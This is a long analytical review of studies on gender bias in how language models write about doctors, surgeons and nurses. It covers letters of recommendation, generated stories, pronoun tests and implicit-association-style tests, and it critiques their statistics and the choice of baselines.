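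Zhao and colleagues combined their measured results for 20 roles, including doctor and nurse but also wife, father and fashion model. Only 18 of the 360 prompts in each language were about doctors, and the study gives no separate result for doctors. Across all roles, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 chose communal words more often for women in nearly all of the six languages tested. In most languages they chose "standout" words, such as "analytical" and "professional", more often for men. The study's list of communal words also includes "meticulous", which describes a technical strength when applied to a surgeon.

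Two other studies from 2024 were about doctors, and their results conflict. Desai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Bias Perpetuates Bias*, asked ChatGPT for six letters supporting the promotion of "a phenomenal surgeon", three for a woman and three for a man. The women's letters mentioned compassion, empathy and inclusivity more often, and the men's mentioned respect, reputation and skill. This pattern almost exactly matches the claim, but six letters are too few to establish it. Six letters can be divided into two groups of three in only 20 ways, so even if all three women's letters had more empathy words than any of the men's, that would happen by chance one time in 20. A similar split could also appear by chance in many other words.

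*Gender Bias in Artificial Intelligence-Written Letters of Reference* (2024) compared ChatGPT's letters for otherwise identical men and women applying to train in otolaryngology (ear, nose and throat surgery). An automated calculator put male-associated words at 39.15% for women and 37.85% for men, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.77). The applicant's school, research and other activities did change the balance of gendered words significantly. Real applicants also differ in these details, so a gap between women's and men's letters could come from what the writer tells the model about each person.

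### ChatGPT-5.0 letters for orthopedic surgery applicants

The study by Mao and colleagues appears to be the only one from 2025 or 2026 to compare the words models use in letters about female and male doctors. There seems to be no comparable study of nurses.

Mao and colleagues wrote 30 pairs of prompts, each pair describing a different relationship between a mentor and an applicant for an orthopedic surgery residency. The prompts in a pair differed only in the applicant's name, "Hannah" or "Eric", and the pronouns. On October 7, 2025, the researchers entered the prompts into ChatGPT-5.0 one at a time, with its memory of earlier conversations turned off, and deleted each chat before starting the next. On October 23 they repeated the experiment with every applicant named "Alex", so that only the pronouns differed.

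The table gives the average percentage of words in selected categories. An asterisk marks a difference with p below 0.05.

| Category | Eric | Hannah | Alex (he) | Alex (she) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic | 2.15 | 2.11 | 2.10 | 2.18 |
| Communal | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Avoid | 1.17 | 1.17 | 1.11 | 1.17 |
| Achievement | 5.35 | 5.32 | 4.94 | 4.85 |
| Power | 1.92 | 1.73 | 1.57 | 1.65 |
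| Communication | 0.59 | 0.80* | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Prosocial | 2.83 | 2.81 | 2.79 | 3.27* |
| Personal pronouns | 9.82 | 10.48* | 9.84 | 9.86 |

Agentic and communal words, the categories closest to the claim about clinicians, showed almost no difference. Eric's letters contained slightly more of both than Hannah's (p = 0.76 for agentic words and 0.86 for communal words), while "she" letters for Alex contained slightly more of both. Letter length did not differ significantly either, at 305 words for Eric and 310 for Hannah.

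These results rule out a large gap but not a small one. Calculating back from the p-values for Hannah and Eric gives a range from about 30% fewer communal words for women than for men to about 25% more. Communal words are so rare in these letters that even a 25% gap would be less than one word per letter. The study would probably have missed a gap of a quarter of a standard deviation, about the size Wan and colleagues found in 2023, because detecting one reliably takes roughly 130 pairs. It therefore cannot show that newer models are less biased than older ones.

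The best evidence for a real difference is in prosocial words, such as "collegial" and "dependable". They made up 2.79% of the "he" letters for Alex and 3.27% of the "she" letters (p = 0.003), a difference of about one and a half words in a letter of about 310 words. But the difference is not statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction for the number of measures.

Hannah's letters also had no more prosocial words than Eric's (p = 0.92). "Hannah" and "she" together are a stronger gender cue than "she" alone, so the difference should have been at least as easy to find. Mao and colleagues suggest that the stronger cue triggered a wider range of gendered language. This could explain why some differences appeared only between Hannah and Eric, but not why the prosocial difference disappeared.

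Mao and colleagues also argue that both runs portrayed women in more interpersonal terms. The smaller differences offer some support for this. Seven of the categories concern relations with other people: affiliation, communal, communication, politeness, prosocial, social behavior and social referents. Women had the higher average in ten of the 14 comparisons across the two runs, which is consistent with a slight real tendency. However, the comparisons are not independent, because the categories' word lists share many words, and ten out of 14 would not be unusual by chance even if they were independent.

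Mao and colleagues' interpretation of auxiliary verbs is weaker. Hannah's letters contained more words such as "can" and "could", which they say may introduce hedging or doubt. If so, tentative words such as "may" and "might" should have been more common too, but they were slightly less common in her letters than in Eric's.

The main comparison used one pair of names, which is another reason to doubt the conclusion that the differences are "systematic", given the results for Mary and James. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that they could have missed subtle differences and that reviewers might not notice the ones they found. The results suggest that ChatGPT-5.0 showed no large difference in agentic or communal language, though a small difference in social language remains possible.

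### Recent texts outside medicine

*Contaminated Collaboration* (2026) used a larger sample of essays. A model wrote 400 from biographies of men and 400 from biographies of women, and a classifier measured the share of agentic sentences. With a neutral prompt, the share was 61.0% for men and 59.1% for women. That difference is about 1.6 standard errors, so it could be due to chance. It is also small, at about 0.12 standard deviations. This is less than half the gap in the Wikipedia-based letters of 2023, but the texts and classifiers differ too much for the comparison to show progress.

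With a deliberately biased prompt, the share for women fell to 28.8%, while the share for men rose slightly to 63.1%. A request for a letter stressing how kind and supportive a female surgeon is could therefore produce text that is much less agentic than the model's default.

Nearly all the evidence on doctors depends on word lists, which may miss differences a reader would notice. Wan and Chang found that list matching correctly distinguished agentic sentences from communal ones only 47% of the time, compared with 92% for their trained classifier. They also describe two biographies that differ clearly in agency but contain no listed word of either kind. The accuracy comparison probably favors the classifier, because they trained and tested it on sentences that GPT-3.5 had rewritten to sound agentic or communal. Still, their findings are a good reason to repeat the orthopedic comparison with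 whole sentences before concluding that Hannah's and Eric's letters were equivalent.

Texts can also differ by gender without differing in warmth or authority. In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026), Leininger, Veit and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and three sizes of Qwen 3 write German résumés from 30 real job-seeker profiles, each combined with 40 names. After they removed names and personal details and made gendered job titles neutral, a simple classifier based only on which words each résumé used could still reliably tell men's résumés from women's.

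Leininger and colleagues traced the clues to subtle differences in how often the models used neutral terms with equivalent meanings, rather than to obviously gendered words. A count of communal and agentic words could miss this pattern. But the pattern is not evidence of a stereotype, because a classifier can use any consistent difference, including one with no bearing on how competent or caring a person seems. German also marks gender in many more nouns than English does, so the result may not hold for English letters about doctors.

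The letter studies also don't cover a common use of these tools, in which a supervisor drafts a letter and a model improves it. AAMC's *AI will now draft your residency recommendation letter* describes a small trial at West Virginia University that used AI to rewrite letters for seven applicants to a family medicine residency. Ten faculty members, who did not know which letters AI had helped to write, rated the AI versions as better overall, but the trial did not measure gendered language. If a supervisor's draft calls a woman compassionate and a man brilliant, the model could keep, strengthen or reduce that difference. Studies that start from a bare prompt cannot show which it does.

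## The gender models give to caring, senior and expert clinicians

In the letter studies, researchers gave a model the clinician's gender and examined the words it chose. Researchers can also supply the words, such as "an arrogant surgeon", and record whether the model writes about a woman or a man. This test has produced much larger differences than the letters did, but these differences are easy to misread.

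### Why a model's usual share of women matters

"The model writes most empathetic surgeons as women" and "the model writes most women surgeons as empathetic" sound alike, but one can be true when the other is false. Suppose two models each write 1,000 stories about surgeons. The figures are invented:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Women surgeons | 800 | 200 |
| Empathetic women | 80 (10% of women) | 60 (30% of women) |
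| Men surgeons | 200 | 800 |
| Empathetic men | 20 (10% of men) | 80 (10% of men) |
| Women's share of empathetic surgeons | 80% | 43% |

Model A describes 10% of both its female and male surgeons as empathetic, so women are 80% of its empathetic surgeons only because they are 80% of all its surgeons. Model B is three times as likely to describe a female surgeon as empathetic as a male one, but most of its empathetic surgeons are men because it writes many more male surgeons.

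A result such as "80% of empathetic surgeons were women" means little without the share of women the model writes when the prompt contains no descriptive word. Adding "empathetic" to the prompt leaves the share of women unchanged in Model A and raises it from 20% to 43% in Model B.

Within a single set of stories, the two directions always agree. If women are more common among the empathetic surgeons than among the rest, then women are also more often empathetic than men. But the prompts "write about an empathetic surgeon" and "write about a female surgeon" produce two different sets of stories, so a model can associate women with empathy in one set and not in the other.

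### Stories about doctors, surgeons and nurses

The largest reverse test on clinicians is still the one Menz and colleagues ran in December 2023 and January 2024. They combined ten ways of asking for a 100-word story with ten ways of ending the request, then submitted each of the 100 prompts five times for each of three professions to each of four models, making 6,000 requests. Three language models then extracted the clinician's pronoun from each story. The researchers settled disagreements between the models by hand and found no errors when they checked 1,000 stories themselves.

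The table shows the percentage of stories that used "she", with the American workforce for comparison.

| | Doctors | Surgeons | Nurses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 50% | 36% | 100% |
| GPT-4 | 84% | 80% | 98% |
| Gemini Pro | 68% | 64% | 100% |
| Llama 2 70B | 79% | 59% | 100% |
| US workforce, 2022 | 39% | 18% | 88% |

In the second part of the study, Menz and colleagues put one of 36 words before the profession, as in "a humble nurse", and submitted another 43,200 requests. Thirty of the words described high or low levels of the "Big Five" personality traits (agreeableness, conscientiousness, extraversion, neuroticism and openness). The other six described high or low seniority.

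When doctors and surgeons were described as "unempathetic", "arrogant" or "impolite", women appeared in fewer than 12% of the stories for each word, in every model. For surgeons, the share fell from 80% in GPT-4 but from only 36% in GPT-3.5, so the effect was much stronger in GPT-4. Praise could not have raised GPT-4's share nearly as much, because women were already in at least 80% of its stories about doctors and surgeons.

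These results fit the claim that models link women with empathy, but fit poorly with the claim about men and medical knowledge, because "incompetent" also produced mostly men. Women appeared in fewer than 12% of the stories about incompetent doctors and surgeons, except in GPT-4's stories about doctors, where they appeared in 31%. The eight words that Menz and colleagues list as producing the fewest women are "arrogant", "impolite", "unempathetic", "incompetent", "procrastinative", "angry", "unimaginative" and "uninquisitive". All eight are criticisms, so the models may just have avoided unflattering stories about women. To separate the effect of warmth from that of flattery, a study would need to include praise for cold clinicians, such as "brilliant but distant", and criticism of warm ones, such as "sentimental".

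Extraversion was the only one of the five traits that did not shift gender consistently across all four models. The words for it contrasted "assertive" and "loud" with "passive" and "quiet", so this result is partial evidence against a general link between men and authority, which should have made assertive clinicians men more often.

Seniority had a clearer effect. In GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, doctors and surgeons described as "senior", "chief" or "experienced" were less often women than those described as "junior", "trainee" or "inexperienced". Gemini Pro showed this difference only for doctors, and GPT-4 showed no significant drop. Women hold a smaller share of senior posts in medicine, so the association at least matches the direction of the real difference.

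None of the traits made a significant difference for nurses. The nurse was a woman in at least 92% of the stories, whether the prompt described a pleasant or an unpleasant person. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) shows how strong this default can be. When a prompt mentioned "the nurse and his partner", most continuations kept the nurse male, but some introduced a new man and turned the nurse into a woman he had met through work.

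Nobody appears to have repeated the Menz experiment on 2026 models. It tested models that are now several generations old, and the results for surgeons already differed by 44 percentage points between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

### Pronoun tests with a doctor and a nurse

Older tests use an ambiguous pronoun. In "the doctor phoned the nurse because she was late for the morning shift", either person could be "she". *Gender bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models* (Kotek, Dockum and Sun, 2023) tested four models on 15 such sentences, varying the pronoun and the order of the two occupations. The models were 6.8 times more likely to choose the stereotypically female occupation when the pronoun was "she", and 3.4 times more likely to choose the stereotypically male one when it was "he". Only 5% of their answers mentioned the ambiguity.

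When names removed the ambiguity, as in "Mary, the doctor, phoned John, the nurse", the models followed the names at least 97% of the time. So they relied on the stereotype mainly when the sentence was ambiguous. Only two of the 15 sentences concerned health care, and the study gives no separate result for them.

Sterlie, Weng and Feragen (2024), in *Generalizing Fairness to Generative Language Models via Reformulation of Non-discrimination Criteria*, gave GPT-4 prompts that had a correct answer. In each prompt, a nurse and a doctor each answered a question from a medical examination. The prompt specified that only one answer was correct and that "she" or "he" was right, and GPT-4 had to identify that person. The table shows how often it chose the wrong one.

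| | "She is right" | "He is right" |
|---|---|---|
| The nurse had the correct answer | 28% | 59% |
| The doctor had the correct answer | 18% | 0% |

Changing "she" to "he" made GPT-4 much worse at recognizing when the nurse was right and better at recognizing when the doctor was. Sterlie and colleagues describe the pattern as reversed for "she", but even with "she", GPT-4 made more errors when the nurse was right than when the doctor was, which suggests it also favored the doctor regardless of gender. Some of the errors were probably medical, since GPT-4 missed 24% of the same questions when they mentioned no clinician.

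In a simpler prompt that avoided the medical difficulty, a doctor and a nurse worked together and "she" or "he" performed an operation. GPT-4 had to say who operated. In 50 trials with each pronoun, it named the doctor every time for "he" and never for "she". In a companion prompt, it always named the doctor when "he" measured a heart rate. Sterlie and colleagues count that as an error too, although doctors also measure heart rates.

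Two later models did better on a related task. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, Vitali and Banaji (2026) told GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet that a man and a woman worked at the same hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse. With no other information, GPT-4o's median estimate of the chance that the man was the doctor was 73%, and Claude's was 67%. When told that the man, or in other trials the woman, had recently performed surgery, both models sharply raised the probability that this person was the doctor. In the 210 trials where Claude had first estimated how many doctors and nurses perform surgery, it put that probability at 100% every time, for both women and men. Evidence about the person's work outweighed gender in these trials, but the format differs too much from the GPT-4 test to prove progress.

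### More women, but in a familiar order

The pronoun tests and the Menz stories seem to conflict. GPT-4 did not treat "she" as the person operating in one study, but wrote 80% of its surgeons as women in another. Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025) suggest how both can be true in *More Women, Same Stereotypes*. They asked ten models for the opening of a story about a named character in each of 106 occupations, 75 times per occupation, and inferred gender from the names. Women made up at least 80% of the characters in 35 occupations, while men did so in only five. Most characters were women even in slightly male-leaning work such as emergency medical care.

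Chen and colleagues then ranked the occupations from most male to most female for each model and compared each ranking with US employment figures and with people's ratings of how masculine each job seemed. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings put every pair of occupations in the same order, 0 if they agree on half the pairs and −1 if they agree on none. All ten models' rankings agreed more closely with the ratings than with the employment figures. Kotek and colleagues had found the same for models' pronoun choices.

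The difference is often small. For GPT-4o, tau was 0.57 with the ratings and 0.54 with employment, which means the rankings agreed on roughly 78% and 77% of pairs of jobs. Some of the difference may come from the method. Employment statistics put writers and authors in one category, while the ratings separate them, so the employment ranking is coarser and harder to match. Both studies also used the same ratings, which date from 2003. The safer conclusion is that the models raised the share of women across all jobs and roughly kept the traditional order of jobs, which is largely the same in the workforce and in the stereotypes.

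### Who the models think is empathetic

In *LLMs Amplify Gendered Empathy Stereotypes and Influence Major and Career Recommendations*, Dai, Ma and Wu (2026) tested the link between gender and empathy without mentioning an occupation. They gave six models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Baidu 12 short descriptions of a "main character" and asked whether the person in each was more likely a man or a woman. They also put the questions to 626 people in China and Western countries.

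Dai and colleagues report that the models chose "woman" 91% of the time on average, compared with 55% for the people. The next table shows, for each facet of empathy, how many percentage points more often the models chose "woman" than the people did. The figures are derived from the study's regression.

| Facet | Example | In English | In Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional empathy | Gets upset when someone cries | 22 | 37 |
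| Attention to others' feelings | Wants to know what happened when others quarrel | 50 | 36 |
| Behavioral empathy | Tries to comfort someone who is crying | 43 | 28 |

Behavioral empathy is the kind closest to what a clinician does for a patient, and it showed a large gap in both languages. But all 12 descriptions were about empathy. There were no neutral ones, such as a character who catches a bus, to show how often the models choose women by default. Chen and colleagues found women in roughly 65% to 80% of stories about all kinds of work, so a general preference for female characters could explain a good part of the 91%.

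A follow-up experiment by Dai and colleagues suggests that the prompt also affects which gender the models choose. The models chose "woman" 91% of the time when told to answer as a woman and 67% of the time when told to answer as a man. The follow-up also allowed "don't know" as an answer, so these figures are not directly comparable with those from the first experiment.

In the last experiment, GPT-4o and a DeepSeek model ranked 16 careers for a high school student whose gender was male, female or unstated. The models had rated eight of these careers, including nurse, social worker and doctor, as needing a lot of empathy. They ranked seven of the eight higher for female students, but ranked doctor higher for male students. The odds of a higher ranking for nurse were about 19 times as great for a female student as for a male one, while the odds for doctor were 2.7 times as great for a male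 student. The link between women and empathy evidently does not extend to every job that needs empathy, and for doctors something else about the occupation, perhaps its status, outweighed it.

### Do models only mirror the workforce?

A common defense of these associations is that models reflect the world as it is. The argument needs three premises:

1. A model's output reproduces the gender pattern of its training text.
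2. The training text reproduces the gender pattern of the real workforce.
3. Output that matches the real workforce is accurate, and accurate output is not biased.

If the first two premises were true, women would have been about 39% of the doctors, 18% of the surgeons and 88% of the nurses in the Menz stories. All 12 actual figures were higher. An equal split fits no better, since only GPT-3.5's doctors, at 50%, match it. At least one of the first two premises must therefore be false for these models. Probably both are, because fiction and old books don't reliably match the real share of women in each job, and later training can change what a model learned from them.

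A weaker version of the argument survives. All four models wrote women most often as nurses and least often as surgeons, which is the order in the workforce. But the models did not mirror its proportions even when Vitali and Banaji asked for explicit probabilities. With 2025 American figures, women are about 42% of doctors and 87% of nurses. If one person is a doctor, the other is a nurse, and one is a man and the other a woman, there are two possibilities:

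- The man is the doctor: 0.58 × 0.87 ≈ 0.505
- The woman is the doctor: 0.42 × 0.13 ≈ 0.055

The chance that the man is the doctor is therefore 0.505 ÷ 0.560, or about 90%, mostly because so few nurses are men. GPT-4o's 73% and Claude's 67% were less stereotyped than the workforce implies for a randomly chosen pair.

"Mirroring" can also mean two things. A model could write 39% of its doctors as women, matching the workforce, or it could guess the more likely gender each time and write every doctor as a man. The second approach would be right for 61% of doctors, compared with 52% for random choices in the right proportions, but the model would never write a doctor as a woman. Something like this may explain why models often exaggerate real gender imbalances. Sterlie and colleagues found that GPT-4 wrote 93% of mathematicians as men, although 39% of real mathematicians were women. Similarly,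 five of the six image generators in *Beyond the Prompt* (2025) drew surgeons as men 92% to 100% of the time.

The third premise is about values as much as facts. Kotek and colleagues respond that women are scarce in some professions because of past barriers, so a model that repeats the pattern helps to prolong it. They cite research on how children adjust their interests to what they think society expects. This argument suggests that repeating a description many times can do harm even if it accurately reflects the workforce.

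The argument is weakest for the personality words. If the drop from 80% women to under 12% with "arrogant" mirrored reality, a male surgeon would have to be at least 29 times as likely to be arrogant as a female one, because the number of women per man falls from four to below about 0.14. For GPT-3.5, which started from 36% women, he would have to be at least four times as likely.

### Real differences between women and men doctors

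Some differences between women and men doctors are real. *Physician Gender Effects in Medical Communication* (Roter, Hall and Aoki, 2002) combined earlier studies of how doctors talk with patients. Women doctors asked more about patients' lives and feelings, talked more about emotions and did more to involve patients in decisions. Their visits were about two minutes, or 10%, longer on average. Women and men did not differ in how much medical information they gave or how well they gave it. In obstetrics and gynecology, men may talk more about emotions than women do.

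This evidence supports at most half of the stereotype. It could justify a set of stories in which women doctors spend somewhat more time on patients' feelings, but not one in which men explain the medicine better. The studies are also more than 20 years old, and they measured conversation rather than arrogance or a lack of empathy. The average gap of two minutes is small compared with the 29-fold ratio above.

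The models' output only partly matches personality surveys. In research that Menz and colleagues cite, women surgeons tend to score higher than men on agreeableness and extraversion, and women doctors score higher on conscientiousness, extraversion and neuroticism but lower on openness. The models also wrote more women when clinicians were described as agreeable or conscientious. However, they wrote more women for high openness and low neuroticism too, which is the opposite of what the surveys found for doctors. A general tendency to associate women with flattering traits would explain all four results.

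### Did developers overcorrect?

Chen and colleagues suspect that the surplus of women comes from later training, in which developers use examples and human ratings to make a model more helpful and less offensive. Developers may have created a new imbalance while trying to correct an old one. As evidence, Chen and colleagues compare GPT-4o and its smaller version with GPT-2 XL, which predates the wide use of such training and made men the main character in 82% of its stories. Women also make up a larger share of doctors in GPT-4 than in older models. Menz and colleagues found 84%, while the earlier studies they cite found about 45% for GPT-2 and 43% in one test of GPT-3.5.

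The comparison cannot isolate the cause, because GPT-2 XL is also much smaller and was trained on different text. A better test would compare one model before and after the later training, using the same prompts.

The figures for nurses are also evidence against a deliberate correction. Women made up about 85% of nurses in GPT-2 but between 98% and 100% in the models that Menz and colleagues tested, whereas a developer who wanted balance would have added men. The increase looks more like a general tendency to make main characters female. Later training may also have made the models' output less varied, so that a mild tendency became nearly automatic.

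The surplus of women also doesn't extend to everyone in a hospital. In *Demographic biases in AI-generated simulated patient cohorts*, men made up 65% of the patients invented by one OpenAI model and 93% of those invented by another, compared with 49% of the UK population. GPT-4 also overrepresented men in 14 of the 15 heart conditions tested in *Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women's cardiovascular symptoms*. Image generators tend to show men in senior medical posts, and up to 90% of the heads of department were men in *Visual representation bias in artificial intelligence–generated depictions*. If developers did overcorrect, the effect was mostly limited to written stories about people at work.

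### Which baseline suits which use

Whether it is biased for 80% of the surgeons in a model's output to be women depends on the baseline, the gender distribution the output is compared with. Menz and colleagues decline to choose a baseline. They note that developers could have a model match current reality, promote a distribution they consider fairer, leave gender out, or let users specify it.

The argument for using the actual workforce as the standard is that readers form beliefs from what they read, and stories in which 80% of surgeons are women hide how few women surgeons there are. But the share of women varies by country, specialty and rank. GPT-3.5's 50% for doctors is too high for the United States but almost exactly right for the United Kingdom, where women recently became a slight majority. The share also differs greatly between pediatrics and orthopedic surgery.

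An equal split has the advantage of not changing with the country or year, and it avoids teaching children that one gender belongs in a job. But it would make half of all nurses men, which is far from true almost everywhere, and it could make real inequality harder to see. An equal split also differs from treating occupations alike. Independence, a criterion that Sterlie and colleagues borrow from research on automated decisions, requires gender and occupation to be statistically unrelated. A model that made 80% of the people in every occupation women would satisfy independence but not an equal split.

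The third option is to infer no gender at all. The case for this is strongest when the clinician is a real person, because a guess based on the workforce will always be wrong about women surgeons and male nurses. Kotek and colleagues hold that the right response to an ambiguous sentence is to say that it is ambiguous. The option has a greater drawback in English fiction, where a story without "he" or "she" can read awkwardly. Models seldom leave gender out unprompted, and only 91 of the first 6,000 requests in the Menz study produced a story with no identifiable gender.

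Many people accept this third standard when they judge others. In a 2019 study by Cao and colleagues, which Vitali and Banaji describe, participants learned that a man and a woman had both performed surgery. About 93% said the two were equally likely to be doctors, and they rated a person who favored the man as unfair and unintelligent. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet rated such a person even more harshly, with medians of 2 and 1 on a seven-point scale.

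Vitali and Banaji call this hypocrisy because the same models had used gender in their own estimates, but the charge is doubtful. In nearly every trial, the models had estimated that exactly 0% of nurses perform surgery. If that is true, anyone who performed surgery is not a nurse, and the person who still favored the man had made a mistake. The models could consistently use the gender makeup of the workforce when they had no other information and reject it once they had information about what each person had done.

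The best choice of baseline therefore depends on the task:

| Use | Suitable baseline | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Inventing staff for a realistic hospital simulation | The workforce for that country, specialty and rank | The simulation should resemble the real hospital |
| Writing a series of stories, career guides or teaching cases | An equal split, or another target the publisher states openly | No single answer is true, and repeated examples shape expectations |
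| Translating, summarizing or answering questions about a real clinician | No inference of gender | A guess may be false, and the text can say that the gender is unknown |
| Testing whether "empathetic" or "senior" changes the gender | The model's own usual share | The test concerns the effect of the word |

The last of these comparisons avoids much of the dispute. Researchers who disagree about whether 80% of a model's surgeons should be women can still agree that describing the surgeons as "unempathetic" should not cut the figure to under 12%. "Senior" is harder to judge, because seniority and gender are related in medicine, and a simulation of a real hospital should include that relationship.

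All four comparisons also need many texts. Menz and colleagues planned 500 stories per profession and model to keep the margin of error within five percentage points. A teacher who generates 12 texts about doctors and gets eight women cannot tell whether the model's usual share of women is 39%, 50% or 84%.

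## Forced-choice tests of power, knowledge and diagnosis

In the letters and stories, a model could mention a clinician's power or leave it out. A forced-choice association test instead gives the model two names and a list of words, and the model must write one of the names after each word.

The forced-choice format comes from psychology. According to the survey *Implicit Bias in LLMs* (2025), Greenwald and colleagues developed the Implicit Association Test in 1998 to measure associations that people may not express when asked directly. Participants sort words by pressing one of two keys, one of which might stand for both "woman" and "family" and the other for both "man" and "career". If people sort faster with these pairings than with the opposite ones, psychologists infer that they associate women with family and men with careers.

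Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, adapted the test for language models by recording which name the model chooses instead of response speed. They wanted an indirect test because GPT-4 looked almost free of bias on direct ones. It overwhelmingly rejected the statement that women are bad at managing people, yet it tended to pick Ben over Julia to lead a management workshop. They warn against comparing the models' scores with people's because the two tests measure different things.

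### How the score works

Jia, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*, used the names Jeffery and Anna with ten words about power. Five suggest having it ("leader", "command", "confident", "strong" and "dominant") and five suggest lacking it ("submissive", "follow", "timid", "weak" and "supportive"). The association score is:

Score = share of power words given to Jeffery + share of powerless words given to Anna − 1

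Suppose a model gives Jeffery every power word except "dominant", and gives Anna every powerless word except "supportive". Four of the five words in each group fit the stereotype, so the score is 4/5 + 4/5 − 1 = 0.6. Scores range from −1, when every word goes against the stereotype, to 1, when every word fits it. A model that gives all ten words to Jeffery scores 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, so a general preference for one name does not count as a stereotype.

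When the two lists are equally long, a score of 0.6 means that the model assigned 80% of the words to the stereotyped name, and a score of 0.4 means that it assigned 70%. A single response is weak evidence, because a model that chose between the names with equal probability for each of the ten words would score 0.6 or more about 5% of the time.

Bai and colleagues print a slightly different formula, which divides by the number of words each name received. Their worked example instead divides by the length of each list, as the formula of Jia and colleagues does. In that example, Julia gets three of seven wedding words and Ben gets six of seven office words, so the result is 0.29 by list length but 0.35 by the printed formula. The two methods agree for Jeffery and Anna above because each name received five words.

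The word "supportive" is a more serious problem. Most studies of letters would class it as communal, and therefore as a sign of warmth, but here it counts as a lack of power. A model that calls Anna supportive because it associates women with kindness gets the same score as one that treats her as weak.

### Power and science in older models

Bai and colleagues tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Stanford in the spring of 2024. Three of their 21 tests are relevant to the claim about clinicians, although none mentions medicine. On average, the models linked men with careers rather than family (0.36), with science rather than the humanities (0.30) and with power (0.26).

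The supplement by Bai and colleagues also gives the scores for two rewordings of the instruction. The table shows the results for power.

| Model | First wording | Second wording | Third wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| GPT-4 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.36 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.77 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.24 | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| Average of all eight models | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.37 |

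The association has the same direction throughout, but its size is unstable. Llama 2 70B's score rose from 0.24 to 0.62 when the researchers rephrased the request, and a pilot study a few months earlier had measured 0.51 for GPT-3.5. Scores from a single wording are therefore a poor basis for ranking models.

GPT-4's average score of 0.16 for the first wording came from switching between a complete stereotype and its opposite, rather than from a slight lean in every answer. The 95% confidence interval, based on 50 responses, runs from −0.12 to 0.43, which is so wide that nearly every response must have scored close to 1 or −1. GPT-4 must therefore usually have given all the power words to one person, who was the man in roughly 58% of responses and the woman in 42%. By the same calculation, Claude 3 Opus gave them to the man about 79% of the time.

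Of the three tests, the science test is closest to medical knowledge, but it uses school subjects. In one response, GPT-4 paired physics, math and engineering with "boy", but paired biology and chemistry, which matter more in medical training, with "girl". That response still scores 0.43. In another example, the model paired both biology and chemistry with "son". A link between men and science as a whole therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a model associates male doctors with greater knowledge.

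### A test built for medicine

Jia and colleagues applied the method to medicine. They made 24 datasets, each with two groups and two opposing sets of words. Five were about gender and covered medical quality, sexuality, medical specialty, medical power and diagnosis. The other 19 dealt with race, religion, health conditions, social class and types of treatment.

Between May and July 2025, ten models each received 50 randomized prompts per dataset. The models were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, two DeepSeek models and six sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3. Each prompt began a new session, and the order of the names and words varied. The gender result is based on 2,500 prompts, 60% of which went to versions of Qwen3.

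The average score for gender was 0.40, so about 70% of the words went to the stereotyped group if the lists were equally long. Gender ranked third of the six categories, behind race (0.61) and socioeconomic status (0.56). The average across all 24 datasets was 0.38.

The figure of 0.40 is difficult to apply to clinicians because the five datasets concern doctors, nurses and patients, and the text of the article gives only their combined average. A strong link between men and power could raise that average even if diagnosis showed no link. "Diagnosis" is also ambiguous, since a test could be about who makes a diagnosis or who receives one. The 0.40 therefore shows that the models had gender stereotypes about medicine in general, but not that they associated men with diagnostic skill.

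Individual scores also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.71 across all 12,000 prompts. This is more than twice what assigning ten words by coin toss would produce. Some of the variation comes from differences between datasets, but it also fits the pattern in GPT-4's answers, many of which were fully stereotyped and a smaller number fully reversed.

**Model size.** Among the Qwen3 models, the smallest scored lowest, averaging 0.22 across all 24 datasets. The middle sizes averaged 0.37 to 0.38 and the largest 0.34. GPT-4o averaged 0.45 and DeepSeek-Chat 0.47. Bai and colleagues had also found higher scores in larger models. Jia and colleagues suggest that the smallest model had learned social stereotypes less well. It may also have been worse at the task itself. A model that assigns words at random will score near zero, so a low score from a very small model is not good evidence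 of fairness.

Some models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Jia and colleagues compared one of these, DeepSeek-Reasoner, with the standard DeepSeek-Chat. The reasoning model's average bias score was 0.32, about a third lower than the standard model's 0.47. Jia and colleagues nonetheless state in the abstract that reasoning did not significantly reduce bias. With 1,200 prompts per model, a gap of 0.15 is around five standard errors if the prompts are independent, so that statement could hold only under a much stricter comparison, such as one based on the 24 dataset averages. They also read some of the reasoning and found plausible medical justifications for biased decisions, although their example concerns patients. Overall, the results suggest that reasoning was associated with a lower bias score but did not remove the bias.

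**Token probabilities.** Before a model writes a name, it gives each possible continuation a probability. Jia and colleagues compared these probabilities for stereotyped and counter-stereotyped pairings. The average difference favored the stereotype by 0.208 in GPT-4o and 0.154 in DeepSeek-V3. The scores are therefore unlikely to be due to chance in which words the models wrote. But the probabilities came from the same kind of task, so they cannot show whether the preference exists outside it.

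### Do the scores predict decisions?

Bai and colleagues tested whether GPT-4's associations affect what it recommends. In a single prompt, the model sorted the words, wrote short profiles of two people and assigned those people to roles such as leader and supporter. Across 617 responses covering all 21 stereotypes, each one-point rise in the association score multiplied the odds of a stereotyped decision by 2.68. (Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not.) A smaller experiment with Llama 3 8B found a similar relationship.

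Jia and colleagues used the same approach for medicine. In their example, Jeffery and Anna are surgeons who must perform the same operation, and the model assigns one the "confident" role and the other the "submissive" role. Across all 24 datasets and ten models, about 66% of valid decisions followed the stereotype. They used logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of an outcome change with a score, to test whether the associations predicted the decisions. The main results are for DeepSeek-Chat.

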